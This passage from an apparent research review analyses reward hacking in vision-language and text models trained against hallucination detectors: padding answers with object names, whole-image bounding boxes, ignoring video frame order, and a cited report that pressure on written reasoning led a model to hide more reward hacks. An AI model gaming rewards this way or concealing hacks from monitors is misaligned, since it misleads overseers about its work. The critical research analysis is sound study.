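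Yao and colleagues attribute the harm to the reward for naming objects, which an answer can earn without saying anything true or useful about them. Suppose an answer about the living room mentions the table, the cup, the laptop and a spoon. The spoon is not on the list, and as one of four content words it lowers the reward by 0.40 points. If the answer also names the cat, the couch and the plant, the spoon is one content word in seven, and the penalty falls to 0.23. With 19 entries on the list, the three extra names also add 0.12 points, while their length subtracts only 0.03. The policy can therefore offset an invented object by listing real ones, just as padding lowers CHAIR-i.

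The check also ignores word order. "The cup is to the left of the laptop" and "the laptop is to the left of the cup" contain the same words, so they get the same reward, although only one is true.

But the penalty could also have caused the harm. It treats every content word outside the list and the reference as a hallucination. If someone asks how to wash the cup, a good answer might mention soap and warm water, neither of which is in the image. If the reference doesn't mention them either, the penalty lowers that answer's score. A policy that avoids such words will tend to give generic answers, which the judge labels as hacking. Yao and colleagues didn't test the two terms separately or count the answers that merely listed objects, so we can't tell which term mattered more.

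The hacking rate also doesn't measure how many false statements the answers contain. An answer that addressed the request but mentioned a spoon that isn't there might not meet any of the judge's criteria for hacking. The experiment does show that a crude check on visual content can make answers less useful.

### Was it the checker's reliability?

Yao and colleagues also trained a policy to answer questions about charts. They again added a check for visual evidence to a reward that already used reference words, but this time Qwen3-VL-235B did the checking. The policy received 1 point if Qwen3-VL-235B judged the answer's main claims to be grounded in the image, 0.25 if partly grounded and −1 if not grounded. The hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%.

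The task changed along with the checker, although Yao and colleagues say that they changed only the checker. The main problem in the safety task is whether to refuse, which hardly arises when someone asks for a value in a chart. The keyword penalty on unlisted words also harms an open-ended answer more than it would harm a number. In addition, the keyword version rewards each additional object, while the other version gives one verdict on the whole answer. Any of these differences could help explain why the rate rose in one case and fell in the other.

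The judge in the chart experiment, Qwen3-VL-235B, also supplied the training reward, whereas in the safety experiments it played no part in training. It had different instructions for judging and for training, so a good score in one doesn't guarantee a good score in the other. But if Qwen3-VL-235B tends to misread a certain kind of chart, the policy could learn to make claims that fit the misreading, and the judge would probably accept them. A fall of 1.5 percentage points is small enough for such shared errors to matter. The levelling-off of Perceval's flags has the same weakness, because Perceval itself measured it.

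A proper test would use both checkers on both tasks, with people or a model from another family as the judge. It would also measure each checker's accuracy on the policies' answers before and after training. Yao and colleagues call one checker reliable and the other unreliable without measuring the accuracy of either, so their experiment can't show how reliable a checker needs to be.

The general claim is easier to believe than this particular comparison. In SENTINEL, where the task and benchmark stayed the same, replacing one object detector with another considerably changed the trained policy's hallucination rate.

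### What carries over to learned detectors

The hacking rates above are weak evidence of how often a policy would exploit a learned detector such as M-HalDetect's or Perceval, because the reward in those experiments was a keyword rule. The rule can't look at the image, it applies the same formula to every answer, and anyone who reads the formula can work out how to exploit it. A trained detector might have noticed that the cup and the laptop had changed places.

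The results apply most directly to rewards that also match words against a list of objects, such as the recall reward in reward-guided decoding. That reward would give the maximum score to a caption that only listed every object in the image. Mañas and colleagues used it only to choose among sentences the policy had already written, but a policy trained on it could learn to write such lists.

Learned detectors can also behave partly like keyword rules. The reward models that identified POVID's planted errors almost perfectly without seeing the images must have relied on the wording. A policy trained against such a model could raise its score by rewording its descriptions, as with a keyword reward, but the developer would have no formula to inspect.

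A learned detector may also mistakenly give some rare phrase a very high score. Yao and colleagues tested an extreme case with a reward that gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, 1 point for answers that contained "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else. They compared three reinforcement learning algorithms on policies of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The hacking rate was 48% to 53% with GRPO and 67% to 68% with RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others but does not divide by the standard deviation. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO, the rate fell from 67.2% for the smallest policy to 45.5% for the largest.

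GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which magnifies noise when scores are close together, also limits the effect of one extremely high score. This may be why it did better than RLOO. Suppose one answer in a group of eight contains the exact sentence and the other seven get −1. RLOO gives that answer an advantage of 6, which would rise to 501 if the sentence were worth 500 points. GRPO gives it $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.6, in both cases. But GRPO was also the slowest of the three to reach a high reward, so it may only have delayed the problem, and about half of its answers still exploited the reward.

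### Guesses, false reasoning and oversized boxes

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* attributes such failures to information that the reward discards. When asked the colour of a cup, a policy may find the cup in the image, read its colour and answer "blue", or it may guess "blue" because many cups are blue. If the reward depends only on the final answer, both methods earn the same reward, and training will favour whichever is easier to learn.

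The survey describes three patterns in vision-language models. In one, the policy guesses from language and makes little use of the image. In another, it reaches the right answer through false or contradictory steps, as the policies trained with plain GRPO often did in the experiments on Perceval's base model. In an example from Yao and colleagues' chart task, the policy answered correctly but invented the visual evidence.

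The third pattern is exploiting a particular metric. Some models that mark objects with boxes have learned to draw a box around the whole image, or to shrink it to a single pixel, because this raised their score. If the object is a cup in a living room, a box around the whole room contains the cup but doesn't show where it is. Developers have added a penalty for the size of the box, which prevents this exploit, but the reward still doesn't measure whether the model has found the cup.

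The survey also sorts exploits by what the policy takes advantage of. A policy may exploit surface features of the text, such as the length that LLaVA-RLHF's reward favoured. It may also find a shortcut to the right answer without doing the intended work, or appeal to the biases of a particular judge. An agent with access to files and tools may alter the test. A captioning policy has no such access, so the first three kinds are relevant when a detector supplies the reward.

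### Video models that ignore the order of events

In the survey's first pattern, the policy relies on something other than the visual evidence. Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, tracked how this reliance develops during training and how a penalty affects it. Xu trained the policy, Qwen3-VL-8B, with a form of GRPO to answer questions about videos. The test had 640 multiple-choice questions about the order of actions and events, each with five options.

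The policy answered every question twice, once with the original video and once with its frames in random order. If an answer depends on the order of events, shuffling should often change it. Xu measured the share of answers that stayed the same, and the training reward could include a penalty based on the same test:

$$r = 0.9\,a + 0.1\,f - \lambda h$$

Here $a$ is 1 if the answer for the original video is right, $f$ is 1 if the answer has the required format, and $h$ is 1 if the answer is right and shuffling doesn't change it. Each is 0 otherwise. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

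Without the penalty, 75% to 78% of answers at the start of training stayed the same when the order of the frames changed. This share rose sharply between about steps 16 and 24 and settled at 91%, so training strengthened an existing tendency. A second run with a different random seed followed nearly the same curve.

A stronger penalty lowered the share of unchanged answers, but it also lowered accuracy:

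| Penalty strength | Answers unchanged by shuffling | Right answers on the original video |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 82% |
| 1 | 67% | 61% |
| 2 | 48% | 55% |

Xu suggests that the shortcut had inflated accuracy, and that the penalty removed the inflated part and left answers that really depended on the video. But the reward itself suggests another explanation. For answers in the required format, it comes to:

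| Answer to the original video | After shuffling | Reward at strength 0 | Reward at strength 1 | Reward at strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Changes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Stays the same | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong | Either | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

At strength 1 or 2, a wrong answer gets a higher reward than a right answer that the policy also gives when the frames are shuffled. Some questions may be answerable from a single frame, and the policy should still answer these correctly after shuffling. For example, if a child falls off a bicycle and a later frame shows the child crying, a viewer can say what happened after the fall without seeing the frames in order. For these questions, the reward encourages the policy to give a wrong answer, or to change its answer whenever the frames look jumbled.

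Xu also reports how many answers were both right and unchanged, so we can work out the other combinations:

| Share of questions | Strength 0 | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, unchanged by shuffling | 78% | 47% | 38% |
| Right, changed by shuffling | 4% | 14% | 17% |
| Wrong, unchanged by shuffling | 13% | 20% | 10% |
| Wrong, changed by shuffling | 5% | 19% | 35% |

Right answers that depended on the order of the frames rose from 4% to 17%, so the penalty may have taught the policy to use the order more often. But wrong answers that depended on the order rose from 5% to 35%, so most of the apparent improvement in watching the video came from questions the policy got wrong. A policy can score well on a measure of whether its answers depend on the image or video even when those answers are false.

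In the run at strength 1, the share of unchanged answers first rose to about 89%, almost as high as without the penalty, and later fell to 67%. Xu then tested whether timing matters by adding the penalty to an unpenalised run at three points and training for 50 more steps. When the penalty began before the sharp rise, the share ended at 60%. When it began during the rise, the share ended between 74% and 78%, and when it began afterwards, the share stayed between 78% and 88%.

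Xu concludes that developers should apply such a penalty early. The first run at strength 1 makes this less certain, because the shortcut formed even with the penalty in place from the start. It reversed only with further training, so the late runs might also have improved if they had continued beyond 50 steps. All of these runs used one model and one kind of penalty, and only the unpenalised run was repeated with a second seed.

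### A text-only experiment with a separate judge

None of these experiments combines a learned hallucination detector, reinforcement learning and a judge that was not part of the training reward. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire came closer in *Features as Rewards*, but with a text-only model. They trained Google's open model Gemma-3-12B to fix false claims in its own long answers about subjects such as law, medicine and history.

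Their detectors were probes, small networks that read a larger model's internal vectors. Gemini 2.5 Pro provided the training labels by checking about 5 million claims in Gemma's answers using web search, and found 23% of them unsupported. The probes learned to reproduce these verdicts, and two more probes learned to reproduce Gemini's judgements of whether a correction or retraction had dealt with the error.

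Each round of training had four steps:

1. The policy writes an answer.
2. Probes find the individual claims and flag those with at least a 70% probability of being false.
3. The policy looks at a flagged claim again and decides whether to keep, retract or correct it.
4. If it retracts or corrects the claim, another probe scores the result. The reward is this score multiplied by ratings of whether the text is readable and specific.

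Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini to score the repairs directly would have cost about $344,000 for the first 300 steps, compared with $3,800 for the probes.

The 58% reduction in hallucination reported in the abstract is for the full system, which flags claims as the policy writes, generates 32 possible repairs for each, and inserts the best one into the text. Only 10 of the 58 percentage points came from the trained policy writing fewer false claims in the first place. Another 13 came from the repairs themselves, and 35 came from the policy making fewer errors later in the answer once its earlier ones had been corrected. An untrained Gemma with the same flags and its own repairs reduced hallucination by about 30%.

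The 10% reduction is the figure comparable to results from methods that train a policy and then use it without a detector. Gemma's answers contained about 15 unsupported claims each before training, so the reduction amounts to one or two fewer per answer. The trained policy's answers averaged 63.4 claims, compared with 63.6 before training, so the improvement did not come from saying less. In 1,000 blind comparisons that also considered completeness and clarity, Gemini preferred the trained policy's answer 50.9% of the time. Many of the experiments on image descriptions lack this kind of check.

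Gemini also measured the remaining hallucinations, and by its measurements the share of successful repairs rose during training. Because Gemini did not score the repairs during training, this suggests that the policy had not merely learned to satisfy the probes. But Gemini had also labelled the probes' training data. If it wrongly accepts certain claims, the probes have probably learned to accept them too, and the final measurement would miss them. Prasad and colleagues checked some of the labels by hand, which reduces this concern but does not remove it.

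Training against a detector can also teach a model to hide what the detector looks for. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but the share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

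Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent something similar by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so the policy could raise its score only by changing the text, not by changing its own internal vectors. They conclude that the policy found it easier to learn to repair claims than to fool the probes, but concede that more training might change this.

Their design also gave the policy little incentive to hide its original errors. The reward depended on how well the policy repaired a flagged claim, and a flag alone carried no penalty. Training with Perceval, by contrast, directly lowered the probability of flagged phrases, so a policy could gain by rephrasing a false statement until Perceval no longer flagged it. The success with Gemma is therefore weak evidence that a policy trained directly against a detector's flags would correct its errors rather than hide them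 from the detector.

It is also unclear how well the method would work for images. A probe can recognise a false claim only if the model's internal vectors contain some sign that it is false. The estimates by Veikherman and colleagues suggest that this holds for most attribute errors but not all. To catch the rest, the detector would need to examine the image independently.
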